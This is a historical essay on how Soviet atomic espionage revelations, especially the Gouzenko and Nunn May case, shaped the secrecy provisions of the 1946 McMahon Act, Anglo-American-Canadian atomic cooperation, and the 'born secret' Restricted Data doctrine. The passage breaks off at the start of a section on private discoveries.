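# How atomic spy revelations reshaped secrecy law and allied cooperation

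## The wartime atomic partnership and the spies inside it

The Manhattan Project was the US Army's wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, with Britain and Canada as junior partners. Several people working on it passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, and Western governments began to find them out in September 1945. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, made nearly all atomic information secret by law and ended most of the sharing with Britain and Canada. President Harry Truman signed it on 1 August 1946, and it came into force on 1 January 1947.

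One early spy case could have influenced the law, but the best-known spy, Klaus Fuchs, could not have, because nobody in London or Washington knew what he had done until 1949. Working out what caused the law requires knowing the order of events and the agreements that the partners kept secret, even from most of Congress.

### What Britain and Canada contributed

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a small mass of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily, would be enough for an atomic bomb. In the summer of 1941 a British government committee known as MAUD reported that a weapon was feasible, and its report helped persuade American officials to speed up their own work. The British project had the cover name Tube Alloys, a term used throughout the secret papers of the period to mean atomic energy.

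By 1943 the American effort had far outgrown the British one, and British scientists crossed the Atlantic to join it. Some went to New York to work on gaseous diffusion, a way of separating uranium-235 by pumping uranium gas through fine barriers. About twenty went to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where physicists designed the bomb.

Canada supplied uranium from a mine on Great Bear Lake and hosted a joint laboratory in Montreal, where British, Canadian and refugee scientists studied reactors that use heavy water to slow neutrons. From 1944, the Cambridge physicist John Cockcroft directed both the laboratory and the new reactor site at Chalk River, Ontario.

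How much Britain and Canada had contributed remained a sore point. *Statement by Prime Minister Attlee and Former Prime Minister Churchill* (1945) described Britain's part to the public on 6 August, the day of the Hiroshima bombing. Eight years later Churchill was still troubled by what he saw as a lack of "awareness in Washington", and he asked for a written history of the joint work. According to the University of Toronto's summary of the draft, Lester Pearson, by then Canada's foreign minister, pressed for a role in the editing so that Canada would receive due credit.

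### What the partners promised each other

President Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) on 19 August 1943. They promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or give third parties information about it without each other's consent. Under the consent clause, Field Marshal Wilson, the senior British military representative in Washington, told the Combined Policy Committee (1945) on 4 July 1945 that his government agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan.

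The United States was bearing most of the cost, so in return for Britain's place in the partnership, Churchill disclaimed any interest in the postwar industrial and commercial benefits of atomic energy beyond what the American president might consider fair.

The two leaders also agreed to limited exchanges of information. Scientists doing research and development could share fully, but only with people in the other country who worked on the same section of the project. Neither country had a general right to information about the design, construction and running of large plants. That information could be exchanged only under special arrangements, made case by case, where these would help to finish the bomb sooner. After the war the British wanted this kind of information, specifically how to build a plutonium factory, but even the wartime agreement had never plainly entitled them to it.

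The Combined Policy Committee, an American, British and Canadian group in Washington, approved such arrangements. It also oversaw the joint programme, shared out scarce materials and settled disputes about the agreement. It had three American members, two British and one Canadian, the minister C. D. Howe. Canada did not sign the agreement, but a letter at the Churchill Archives Centre (1943) shows that Churchill sent the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, a copy for his "most secret information" on the day it was signed. The agreement took effect that day, but Britain did not publish the text until 1954, according to the treaty record in UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943).

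In September 1944, a month after Fuchs arrived at Los Alamos, Roosevelt and Churchill went further at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. They initialled a short aide-mémoire (a written note of a conversation) agreeing that their governments would continue to cooperate fully on atomic energy after Japan's defeat, for both military and commercial purposes, until both sides chose to end the arrangement. They also rejected telling the world about the bomb. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) includes a further point, missing from the State Department's printed version, that called for enquiries into the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had been urging openness towards the Soviet Union.

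The Hyde Park promise was open-ended, and hardly anyone knew of it. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, the responsible American officials had no authenticated text, and Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had to ask the British for one. Churchill enclosed a photostat with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* and explained that "a trusted officer" had flown out with it.

Truman, King and Clement Attlee, who had replaced Churchill as prime minister, met in Washington in November 1945 and produced one public document and one secret one. Truman read the public declaration to reporters on 15 November (transcript, Truman Library, 1945). The three leaders offered to exchange fundamental science with any nation that would do the same. They would withhold detailed information about industrial uses until enforceable international safeguards existed, reasoning that the methods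 were largely the same as those used to produce weapons. They asked for a United Nations commission to work out these safeguards.

The next day, in a secret memorandum, they declared that they wanted "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy" among their three countries, and they asked the Combined Policy Committee to recommend how to arrange it. R. Gordon Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic affairs, later wrote a history of these dealings, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, which describes the memorandum as signed. Acheson (1946) called it "initialed" in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*.

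General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, and Sir John Anderson, who had come to Washington with Attlee, drafted a companion paper outlining a new agreement that would have replaced the entire Quebec Agreement, including Churchill's commercial disclaimer. The Combined Policy Committee's minutes for December 1945 already record two views of the paper's status. Robert Patterson, Stimson's successor, described it as a preliminary working paper that set out headings for discussion, while Lord Halifax, the British ambassador, took it as guidance on how to carry out what the three leaders had decided.

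No new agreement followed. Truman told Attlee in 1946 that "full and effective cooperation" covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it might oblige the United States to help Britain build a plutonium reactor. American officials also disliked the idea of such a plant in a country as exposed to attack as Britain. Another obstacle was legal. The United Nations Charter requires members to register their treaties, so a revised agreement would have had to become public during negotiations on international control. The British complained that cooperation was neither full nor effective, and the committee's talks broke off.

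Arneson describes these quarrels one by one without mentioning spies. He was writing a diplomatic briefing at a few hours' notice, so the omission is only weak evidence that espionage played no part. He does show that these quarrels were enough to divide the partners without espionage. The Quebec Agreement remained in force until January 1948, when the three governments replaced it with a looser arrangement called the modus vivendi.

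### Who in Congress knew

Roosevelt made the wartime agreements on his own authority and did not put them before Congress. The declaration of November 1945, however, was public. A photograph at the Truman Library shows Senator McMahon, for whom the 1946 Act was named, standing behind the three leaders after the signing, along with Congressmen Charles Eaton and Sol Bloom. McMahon therefore knew that the three countries were acting together on atomic energy. But the memorandum of the next day was secret, and the Combined Policy Committee treated its own papers as Top Secret and kept the master copies in the War Department.

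The McMahon Act created the Atomic Energy Commission and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The Commission, a civilian agency, took over the Manhattan Project's laboratories and factories on 1 January 1947 and ran the American atomic energy program until 1975. Congress supervised the Commission through the Joint Committee, where senators and representatives sat together, as the attendance list in the State Department's *Record of the Meeting of the Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy* (1949) shows.

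The best evidence of what Congress had not known comes from officials who were trying to inform it. In November 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal recorded a plan by Under Secretary of State Robert Lovett to brief committees of both houses before opening new talks with the British. In January 1948 Lovett told the Joint Committee he was happy that its individual members now knew the American position on cooperation, "as was not formerly the case" (*Mr. Lovett's remarks to JCCAE*).

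Lovett was politely admitting that earlier policy had bypassed members of Congress. His remark does not show which members had known what, or when, but it makes it likely that most of the legislators who voted for the McMahon Act did not know that two presidents had promised Britain continued cooperation.

### The spies and what they passed

Alan Nunn May, a British physicist and secret Communist, moved to the Montreal laboratory with a team from Cambridge in 1943 and led a group there under Cockcroft. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alan Nunn May*, he had already passed on a confidential American report about possible German atomic weapons. Early in 1945 Lieutenant Angelov of Soviet military intelligence called at his Montreal flat and asked for information and samples. Nunn May gave him a written report on atomic research and two uranium samples. One was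 about a milligram of slightly enriched uranium-235 oxide in a glass tube, and the other was roughly a tenth of a milligram of uranium-233, an artificial isotope, on platinum foil. On 9 August 1945, three days after Hiroshima, Angelov's chief in Ottawa, Colonel Zabotin, telegraphed further information from Nunn May to Moscow, including that the bomb dropped on Japan used uranium-235 and that the magnetic separation plant at Clinton, Tennessee, produced about 400 grams of it a day. Nunn May accepted at least $700 and two bottles of whisky, though he said he took the money against his will.

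How much this helped the Soviet Union is disputed. Nunn May maintained that his report mostly contained the kind of information that had since been made public or soon would be. After hearing from Cockcroft on this question, the Canadian investigators had no doubt that the information was important. But Nunn May worked on reactors and had no part in designing the bomb. The samples were far too small to build anything with, although a chemist could learn something from them.

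Fuchs was much better placed. He was a German Communist who had fled to Britain in 1933 and joined Tube Alloys in 1941. According to *Klaus Fuchs*, an account by the British security service MI5, he offered his help to the Russians late that year. From 1942 he met a Soviet agent, Ursula Beurton, in the Oxfordshire town of Banbury and gave her secret documents. He went to the United States with the British scientists in 1943, worked on gaseous diffusion in New York and moved to Los Alamos in August 1944. He met his American contact, Harry Gold, whom he knew only as "Raymond", in New York and later in Santa Fe. In June 1945 he gave Gold a description of the plutonium bomb, several weeks before its first test. In 1946 he took a senior post at Harwell, Britain's new atomic research establishment. MI5 reviewed his record there and found nothing incriminating, and he went on spying. MI5 judged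 that his material, together with that of other sources, helped the Russians make rapid progress towards what was in effect a copy of the American bomb. It is harder to say how much time it saved them, partly because Fuchs's confession was incomplete.

Four other people belong in the story, and the evidence against them is uneven.

- David Greenglass, an American army machinist at Los Alamos, passed sketches of the explosive lenses that squeeze the plutonium core. He confessed, but the value of his rough drawings is disputed.
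- Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents information about the plutonium bomb from late 1944. The United States never charged him, and how long he kept it up is uncertain.
- Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist, worked on reactors in Canada and then at Harwell, and fled to the Soviet Union in 1950. Nobody has proved that he passed secrets before then, and he denied it.
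- Donald Maclean, a British diplomat in Washington from 1944 to 1948, served for part of that time as a secretary of the Combined Policy Committee. He was certainly a Soviet agent. The open question is how much atomic material he handed over, and it probably concerned policy and uranium supply more than weapon design.

### Theft and revelation

In these cases, it is easy to confuse the theft of a secret with the revelation of that theft. The theft occurs when a spy hands over the secret, and the revelation comes when someone on the losing side learns of it, often the government first and the public later. The theft does the military damage, but only the revelation can lead to a change in the law, since legislators cannot react to a loss they have not heard about.

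Igor Gouzenko's defection shows how far apart these moments can be. Gouzenko was the cipher clerk of Colonel Zabotin, the military attaché at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa. On the night of 5 September 1945 he walked out with telegrams and other papers, and eventually told his story to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. By then Nunn May had handed over his samples. An index in a file at The National Archives in London lists an 18 September telegram to the head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service about the interrogation of "Corby", Gouzenko's cover name. On 6 October the Canadian government quietly gave itself the power to detain suspects.

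The governments then had to decide whether to make the matter public. On 9 October the MI5 officer Roger Hollis (1945) telegraphed to the Canadian police that the main question was prosecution "with attendant publicity". He wanted a quick decision because delay would let the agents perfect their stories and burn their papers. The American Federal Bureau of Investigation was already involved in the planning, but the public heard nothing for another four months. On 5 February 1946 the Canadian government ordered an inquiry under two judges, and on 15 February King announced it. Taschereau and Kellock (1946) heard some 116 witnesses and completed *The Report of the Royal Commission* on 27 June, five weeks before Truman signed the McMahon Act. News of the case had reached Congress while it was still working on the bill.

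During the four months of silence, the three leaders knew privately about the spy case but still promised each other "full and effective cooperation" in November. The index at The National Archives also lists a meeting that Sir John Anderson attended with MI5 on 24 October 1945. About three weeks later, Anderson was in Washington, working with Groves on the outline of a closer partnership.

The table gives the dates for all six men. Its last column compares the date of each man's public revelation with the signing of the McMahon Act on 1 August 1946.

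| Spy | When he spied | When a government learned of it | When the public learned of it | Public revelation and the McMahon Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Nunn May | 1945, with an earlier leak in wartime Britain | September 1945 | February to March 1946 | About five months before |
| Klaus Fuchs | Late 1941 to 1949 | 1949; he confessed in January 1950 | February 1950 | Three and a half years after |
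| David Greenglass | Late 1944 to 1945 | June 1950 | June 1950 | Nearly four years after |
| Theodore Hall | From late 1944; end date uncertain | 1950 | 1995 to 1996 | About half a century after |
| Bruno Pontecorvo | Unproven | No proof; he fled in September 1950 | October 1950 (his disappearance) | More than four years after |
| Donald Maclean | Mid-1930s to 1951 | Spring 1951 | June 1951 (his disappearance); official confirmation in 1955 | Nearly five years after |

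The museum dates Nunn May's arrest to March 1946 and the Canadian commissioners date it to February, but both dates fall well before the Act. The earliest defensible date for Fuchs is July 1949, when the Act was almost three years old. MI5 says its officers began intercepting his letters and telephone calls that month, and he confessed nearly six months later.

So when Congress voted in the summer of 1946, Nunn May was the only one of the six whom any Western government had identified as a spy. Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb, the most damaging of the thefts, had been in Soviet hands for about a year, but the people drafting a law to protect the secret did not know this.

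## What the first spy revelations changed in the 1946 Act

It is easy to conclude that the Canadian spy case produced the secrecy provisions of the McMahon Act. In December 1945 Senator McMahon introduced a bill that favoured the free exchange of scientific knowledge. In February 1946 the public learned that Soviet agents had been collecting atomic secrets in Canada, and by April a Senate committee had rewritten the bill to make nearly all atomic information secret. Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

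1. McMahon's first draft was open.
2. News of the spy case broke while a Senate committee was revising the draft.
3. The committee then tightened it.
4. Members of Congress talked about Soviet espionage, so the news explains why they tightened it.

The dates are right, but military lawyers had written a stricter bill before Gouzenko defected, and the committee had several other reasons to distrust McMahon's draft.

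### Two bills written before the news

The earlier bill was named after its sponsors, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, General Royall of the War Department and a private attorney, William Marbury, worked on it with the Interim Committee, which advised on wartime atomic policy. They wanted maximum security and lasting military control. In *Liminal 1946*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) dates the drafting to the final weeks of the war and adds that Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the leading administrators of American wartime science, helped.

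Truman urged Congress to pass the bill on 3 October 1945. He conceded that restricting scientific communication "may seem drastic and far-reaching", but argued that the bomb involved forces too dangerous for the usual rules (Wellerstein, 2012, *A tale of openness and secrecy*). Truman may already have heard about Gouzenko in private, but the lawyers who wrote the bill began work before Gouzenko had revealed anything.

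The May-Johnson bill would have handled secrets much as the Army and Navy did. Wellerstein explains that the new atomic commission would have issued guidelines on what was secret. Officials would have stamped documents accordingly, and the Espionage Act of 1917 would have applied to anyone who leaked them. A history by the US Energy Department's Office of Nuclear and National Security Information describes the bill's controls as strict and its penalties as "impressive".

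Groves, Bush and Conant told a House committee that the commission needed these sweeping powers because only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic energy. Three of the project's most famous physicists, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings. Many of their colleagues in Chicago and at Oak Ridge did not, according to the history *The Manhattan Project*. They organised, lobbied senators and turned opinion against the bill, and by the end of the year Truman had withdrawn his support.

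McMahon was a first-term senator who saw an opportunity in atomic energy. He persuaded the Senate to create a Special Committee on Atomic Energy, became its chairman, and introduced his own bill on 20 December. Its secrecy section, titled "Dissemination of Information", would have let "basic scientific information" circulate freely and allowed the commission to restrict only "related technical information", again through the Espionage Act. The bill defined basic information to include theory and results, meaning what could be achieved, but not the processes and techniques for achieving it. Under that definition, the fact that gaseous diffusion separates uranium-235 would presumably have been free to circulate, while the construction of the barriers would have been secret.

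McMahon's original bill would have let the commission restrict technical information, so Wellerstein goes too far when he remarks, in a reply to a reader of his 2013 essay, that it had "no secrecy provisions whatsoever". The bill also proposed a complete government monopoly of fissionable material and required inventors to assign the related patents to the commission, with compensation. It was open about science but restrictive about nearly everything else, so the committee had less to change in the spring than the usual account implies.

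The table compares the bills with the final Act and shows what the public had heard about spies at each stage.

| Version | What would be secret | Spy news by then |
|---|---|---|
| May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | Whatever the new commission chose to classify | None |
| McMahon's draft, 20 December 1945 | Technical information that the commission chose to restrict | None |
| Senate committee's redraft, April 1946 | All "Restricted Data", until the commission released it | Canadian inquiry and arrests, Nunn May's arrest, interim findings |
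| Final Act, 1 August 1946 | The same, with FBI checks on staff and a maximum penalty of death | The same, plus the full Canadian report |

### Groves, the leak and the arrests

Groves had been arguing for tight control well before the public knew of any spy. He appeared before McMahon and nine other senators on 28 November (hearing record of the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy, 1945). TIME reported that he wanted the country to go on making bombs, at about $500 million a year, "under complete governmental control" until a workable international policy existed. He thought any such policy would need inspectors free to enter "every man's house" throughout the world. Two Nobel laureates followed him and disagreed. Harold Urey believed international inspection could work, and Irving Langmuir told the senators that secrecy would not save the United States.

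When hearings on McMahon's bill opened in January, Groves opposed it. According to *The Manhattan Project*, he complained that its security provisions were weak, that it gave the military too small a role, and that it put the bombs in civilian custody. He also objected to full-time commissioners because he thought more eminent people would accept a part-time post.

In February, Wellerstein says, Groves leaked information about Gouzenko to the press. Groves was not especially worried about the Canadian ring, because he had kept the Canadians away from whatever he considered really important. But the story badly hurt the scientists campaigning against secrecy.

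If Wellerstein is right, Groves already wanted a stricter bill and helped spread the news, so it did not reach Congress as an outside shock. The story was true, however, and could still have moved senators whatever the leaker's motive. The Canadian government could also hardly have detained a group of suspects for long without explaining itself, so Groves probably affected the timing and tone of the coverage more than whether there was any. Still, part of the news's apparent effect was due to the earlier campaign for secrecy.

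Some of the coverage was also much more frightening than the facts. *Russia is named principal in atomic bomb intrigue*, a press report that survives in a transcription on a history forum, claimed that a Soviet agent had obtained plans of the atomic bomb and samples of the metal in it. Nothing Nunn May had passed on came close to plans of the bomb. The report also described a quarrel in Washington between the Justice Department, which wanted arrests, and the State Department, which did not want to upset relations with Moscow. The transcription is weak evidence of what happened, but better evidence of what a newspaper reader, or a senator, might have believed at the time.

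At the start of March, Congress heard of the Canadian arrests and read the first official findings within days of each other, because officials on both sides of the Atlantic were working to a common timetable. An index at The National Archives lists telegrams sent between 2 and 4 March about the exact time of the arrests, the coordination of the arrest of "Primrose" (Nunn May's cover name) and the text of the commissioners' first report. One telegram withdrew an earlier suggestion of delay.

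### What the committee changed in April

In April, after months of meeting almost every day, McMahon's committee revised the bill's statement of policy to make all development of atomic energy subject to the "paramount objective" of defence and security. It renamed the secrecy section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and deleted the declaration that free dissemination was the guiding principle. One of its drafts would also have let the Secretaries of War and the Navy add their own rules on military information.

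The committee gave up trying to separate science from technique and instead created a single category, Restricted Data, which covered nearly everything about atomic weapons, fissionable material and atomic power until the commission decided that publication would do no harm. It also created a Military Liaison Committee, which gave the armed services an official voice in the commission's work. McMahon (1946), in *Atomic energy act of 1946*, reported the new version to the Senate on 19 April, about nine weeks after the Canadian prime minister had announced the inquiry.

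Nine weeks is quick, and Wellerstein thinks the connection was real. He writes that the spy scare caused McMahon and his colleagues "to change their tune a bit". The claim is modest, and it comes from a short answer to a reader's question, in which he summarized an argument he was preparing for a book. In *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, Quist is more cautious still, writing that the news of espionage reinforced worries Congress already had about the law.

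The senators' motives are harder to document than the text they wrote, because they did some of this work in closed sessions. Hewlett and Anderson (1962) had access to classified files for *The New World*, their official history of these years. But Richard Hewlett was the Atomic Energy Commission's chief historian, and by his account its officials could alter what he wrote, which is a reason for some care in using the book on the origin of the Commission's powers.

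### Whether the senators needed persuading

TIME's *THE CONGRESS*, written five months into the committee's arguments, described the members as agreed on one point, that the United States should keep the secret. They disagreed about whether civilians or soldiers should guard it. The scientists who insisted that there was no secret to guard had made little impression.

This weakens the view that the spy case converted the committee, but does not refute it. The five months of argument included weeks both before and after the news, and a magazine summary cannot show when each senator made up his mind. The committee's membership is stronger evidence against that view. Edwin Johnson, who had sponsored the strict October bill, sat on the committee throughout, and most of his colleagues were more conservative than the scientists who had helped shape McMahon's draft. The committee would probably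 have tightened the December text even without the spy case.

The political bargain of that spring is further evidence that McMahon's side would have had to make concessions on secrecy even without the spy news, though the news may have made it concede more. The scientists mainly feared military control, and Wellerstein explains that by April their movement had lost much of its energy. They wanted Congress to pass a bill that did not put the Army in charge. The April changes satisfied the War Department and most of the legislators who had thought the bill lax. McMahon's side appears to have conceded on secrecy to save civilian control, and it succeeded. TIME reported that when the House later tried to put a military member on the commission, the senators held out for five civilians and the House gave way.

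The scientists had another reason not to resist very hard. Quist points out that so many leading academics had worked in secret during the war that peacetime controls seemed less strange to them than they would have in 1939.

### The weakness of the Espionage Act

Both early bills relied on the Espionage Act, which the War Department considered too weak. Secretary Patterson told McMahon's committee that the Act did not clearly prohibit even government employees from passing on military information by word of mouth or in a personal letter, unless prosecutors could prove subversive intent. The Act also did not cover information that private individuals had discovered for themselves.

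Nunn May's case had nothing to do with either gap. American prosecutors could not reach him, and his intent would have been easy to prove. A senator who studied the Canadian case would have found reasons for better vetting and closer supervision, but very little that concerned the wording of the Espionage Act.

But senators do not always reason that carefully, and the case made any possible leak feel urgent. A committee could easily have left Patterson's technical complaint for another year, but that became much harder once newspapers were reporting on Soviet spies. In this sense, Quist's word "reinforced" seems right.

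### Why the line between science and technique failed

McMahon's distinction would also have been flawed without the spy revelations, because in atomic physics a basic result can be exactly the information a weapons programme needs.

Quist gives an example from 1940, before the United States entered the war. Physicists there, prompted by Leo Szilard, voluntarily withheld a paper that measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. The measurement showed that graphite, a form of carbon, would work well in a reactor. German scientists got a similar measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Their programme might have gone differently had they read the American paper. Such a measurement is plainly basic scientific information, and anyone could have published it under McMahon's December draft.

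The committee came to the same conclusion in general terms. Quist writes that Congress regarded atomic weapons, atomic power and atomic science as largely inseparable. Legislators were also aware of how little they knew. The opening section of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes the subject as a field in which "unknown factors are involved".

While the committee was at work, nine young physicists at the University of Pennsylvania were trying to show that scientific secrecy was futile, according to Wellerstein. The group, led by William Stephens, had spent the war on radar and had no connection with the Manhattan Project. In the autumn of 1945 they set out to reconstruct the bomb from prewar journals and the government's own published history of the project. The manuscript they sent to their publisher in early 1946 described implosion, the method of squeezing the core that had worked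 at Nagasaki. The government kept implosion secret until 1951.

The Army's reviewers did not know how to handle the physicists' manuscript. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, advised the War Department to make no comment, since the physicists had not used any of the project's work. In July an Army official went to Philadelphia and accused them of having seen secret reports, because they knew the word "implosion". Stephens replied that it was in Webster's dictionary. Groves insisted that the section on bomb design be removed, and the physicists agreed, although no law clearly required them to.

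Nothing in Wellerstein's account suggests that the senators defined Restricted Data with the Pennsylvania manuscript in mind. He thinks they gave no thought to information that private people might generate, because the government was about to own almost the whole field. Patterson's testimony had raised this point, which sits a little uneasily with Wellerstein's view, but the senators may have heard the warning without drafting a clause to meet it. Whatever they intended, the manuscript shows that atomic information could get out without a spy. A category that covered "all data" addressed that danger in a way that a tougher law against spies would not have.

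The Manhattan Project was the most likely model for the committee's idea of Restricted Data, information that stayed secret until somebody released it. Everything in the project had been secret, and in November 1945 Groves had asked its senior scientists for rules on what could be released. The office that applied those rules began full operation in March 1946, while the committee was redrafting the bill. A scientist who wanted to publish wartime research sent it to a reviewer, and it stayed secret until the reviewer released it.

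Wellerstein describes the clause as the last of several awkward attempts to let the commission enforce secrecy without letting it decide what was secret. Congress would define the secret category, and the commission could only remove information from it. He considers the result worse than the May-Johnson bill, which would at least have treated atomic secrets like any others. The legislators wrote a secrecy rule with almost no limits while partly trying to restrict an agency's discretion, which is odd if one thinks of the Act as a response to spies.

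### Relations with Moscow

The spy case was one of several signs in early 1946 that the wartime alliance was finished. In February George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, sent a long telegram arguing that Soviet leaders believed they were in permanent conflict with the West. Churchill gave his "iron curtain" speech in Missouri the same week Nunn May was arrested. With so much happening at once, the effect of any single piece of news is very hard to isolate.

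Kennan's telegram was a confidential message to the State Department, so it could have had little direct influence on the committee in February, but the general mood could have influenced everyone. A legislator who expected years of hostility with the Soviet Union had enough reason to keep atomic information within the United States even without the Gouzenko case.

There is some evidence that secrecy was not the inevitable answer to that mood. In March, after the spy story had broken, a group of government advisers under David Lilienthal completed a plan for international control of atomic energy. It deliberately relied on controlling uranium and the plants that used it, rather than on secrecy. But the plan needed Soviet agreement, and by September Bernard Baruch, the US negotiator at the United Nations, had told Truman that he saw no prospect of it.

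### The House adds its own provisions

The Senate passed the bill on 1 June. The House Military Affairs Committee held hearings on it from 11 to 26 June, which were printed as *Atomic energy* (1946). Taschereau and Kellock completed their full report on the Canadian case on 27 June, too late to affect the Senate's redraft, but House members could draw on its findings when they debated the bill in July.

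In a bitter debate, conservatives charged that the bill was a liberal plot to give the secret of the bomb to the Soviet Union. They proposed to bar the commission from ever declassifying military information, to require a unanimous vote before it released anything else, and to return the whole project to the Army for five years. A motion to send the bill back to committee failed by only nine votes. The House then passed an amended bill by 265 votes to 79, according to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, and the two chambers agreed on a compromise on 26 July.

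The senators removed most of the House's amendments, but Wellerstein notes two that survived. One required the FBI to investigate every employee with access to Restricted Data, and the other raised the maximum penalty for betraying it to life imprisonment or death.

The background investigation and the death penalty fit the spy case much better than anything the Senate had done in April. Nunn May was an insider whom the authorities had trusted without discovering that he was a Communist, and a background investigation is the obvious remedy for that. The death penalty was aimed at people who meant to harm the country. If the spy news directly caused any part of the Act, it was most likely these two provisions.

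### What the news caused, hastened and justified

Truman had asked for a secrecy law in October, and even McMahon's December draft included a power to restrict technical information, so the spy revelations did not cause the decision to have such a law.

The first spy revelations probably sped up the April redraft and made it stricter. Without them, a conservative committee, a dissatisfied War Department and an unworkable distinction would still have pushed the bill towards secrecy, but McMahon might have kept his declaration in favour of free dissemination, perhaps with exceptions. The timing and Wellerstein's judgement support this, but they fall well short of proof.

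The idea that information could be secret from the moment it existed came mainly from wartime practice and the difficulty of saying where physics ended and bomb-making began, and much less from the spies. For legislators who already wanted the Army to keep control, the Canadian case was largely a justification, and Groves's help in publicising it suggests that he understood its value. Only the FBI investigations and the heavier penalties look like direct responses to spying, and even for these, the evidence for a causal link is how well they fit the facts and when the House added them.

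## Restricted Data, the information that is secret from its creation

The rule that the Senate committee wrote in April 1946 rests on a single sentence. In the McMahon Act, Congress defined Restricted Data as "all data" concerning three subjects:

- "the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons"
- "the production of fissionable material", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of fissionable material to produce power.

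The sentence excluded anything that the Atomic Energy Commission decided it could publish "without adversely affecting the common defense and security".

These subjects cover far more than bombs. The second includes every way of enriching uranium or making plutonium, and the third includes civilian power stations. The words "all data" also set no threshold of importance, so a routine measurement from a reactor counts as much as the workings of a weapon. The sentence originally mentioned the manufacture and use of weapons but not their design. Congress added "design" in 1954, which probably changed little, since it is hard to explain how to manufacture a bomb without describing it.

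### Secret without anyone classifying it

Quist explains that information belongs to the category of Restricted Data from the moment it originates, as long as it fits the definition. Other information normally becomes secret when an official decides that releasing it would do harm and marks it secret. With Restricted Data, officials can decide whether something fits the definition, and they can release it, but they do not make it secret. The Act does not call Restricted Data "classified", but Quist infers that it is from the provisions for declassifying it.

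Because only the Commission could release anything, it inherited a backlog of hundreds of thousands of wartime documents in January 1947. Its staff had to review them before anyone could publish them, and more than a year passed before they released much. In August 1948 the Commission declassified all work on mathematics and instruments, and most basic physics and biology. It withheld anything involving fission, weapons or the properties of elements heavier than thorium, so research on uranium, plutonium and reactors remained secret.

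Quist notes one exception to secrecy from birth. Under rules published in 1967 and 1972, researchers could work openly on new ways of separating isotopes, apart from gaseous diffusion and the gas centrifuge, until a method looked capable of producing practical quantities of bomb material, at which point the information became classified.

The phrase "born secret" came later than the law. Hewlett, the Commission's historian, traced the idea in a study that the House Committee on Government Operations printed in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). He found that the Commission and its staff relied on the idea throughout the agency's existence but almost never used the equivalent phrase, "born classified". The earliest use of "born secret" in his study is in a June 1967 letter to the Commission from the New York City Bar Association, though somebody may well have used it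 before then. The lawyers wrote that atomic data was "born secret", while all other defence information was "born free". The phrase became widely known through a 1979 court case, and DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981) titled their book about the case *Born Secret*.

### Whether the category covers private ideas

The definition does not specify where the data must come from. Hewlett writes that the Commission applied it even to information generated "in the mind of a private citizen working in his own home". The Commission argued that "all data" included private work because Congress had made no exception for it.

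Government lawyers were uneasy about this almost from the start. In July 1947 Attorney General Tom Clark advised the Commission that there was "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover private work. But he admitted that applying the law to such work would raise difficulties, and suggested that Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words, such as "whatever the source of origin". The Commission forwarded his letter to the Joint Committee, but Congress did not act on it.

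Another section of the Act supports the Commission's reading. Anyone who made an invention useful for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons had to send the Commission a complete description within sixty days, unless they applied for a patent instead. Congress had therefore considered at least private inventors. This does not show that Congress meant to silence them, because the reporting duty would have been useful either way.

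### The penalties

The Act punished people who passed on or acquired Restricted Data, or who stole or destroyed material containing it, but not people who merely thought of something secret. The maximum sentence depended on the offender's intent.

| What the person did | State of mind | Maximum penalty in 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Communicated, acquired, removed or destroyed the data | Intent to injure the United States | Death or life imprisonment, if the jury recommended it; otherwise 20 years and $20,000 |
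| The same | Intent to secure an advantage to any foreign nation | 20 years and $20,000 |
| Communicated the data | Reason to believe that someone would use it to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | 10 years and $10,000 |

A death sentence therefore required both a jury's recommendation and proof of intent to injure the United States. A spy who persuaded the jury that he had only wanted to help the Soviet Union could not be executed, but he could still be imprisoned for twenty years. The phrase "any foreign nation" also included friendly ones, so an American who gave Restricted Data to Britain to help the British programme risked the same prison term. Only the Attorney General could order a prosecution.

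None of these offences covered someone who disclosed Restricted Data without hostile intent or any reason to expect harm. Prosecutors also could not use the new penalties against the wartime spies, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. In 1951 they tried David Greenglass's sister and brother-in-law, Ethel and Julius Rosenberg, under the Espionage Act of 1917.

Congress later dropped the death penalty for these offences. By 1976 the maximum sentence was life imprisonment, and the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* keeps that maximum and sets a fine of up to $100,000. In 1954 Congress added a lesser offence of disclosing the data to someone not authorised to receive it, which now carries a fine of up to $12,500 under the U.S. Code.

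### One discovery under four laws

A physicist with no security clearance or government contract could work out a new principle for an atomic weapon at home from published journals. Frisch and Peierls did something similar in Birmingham in 1940.

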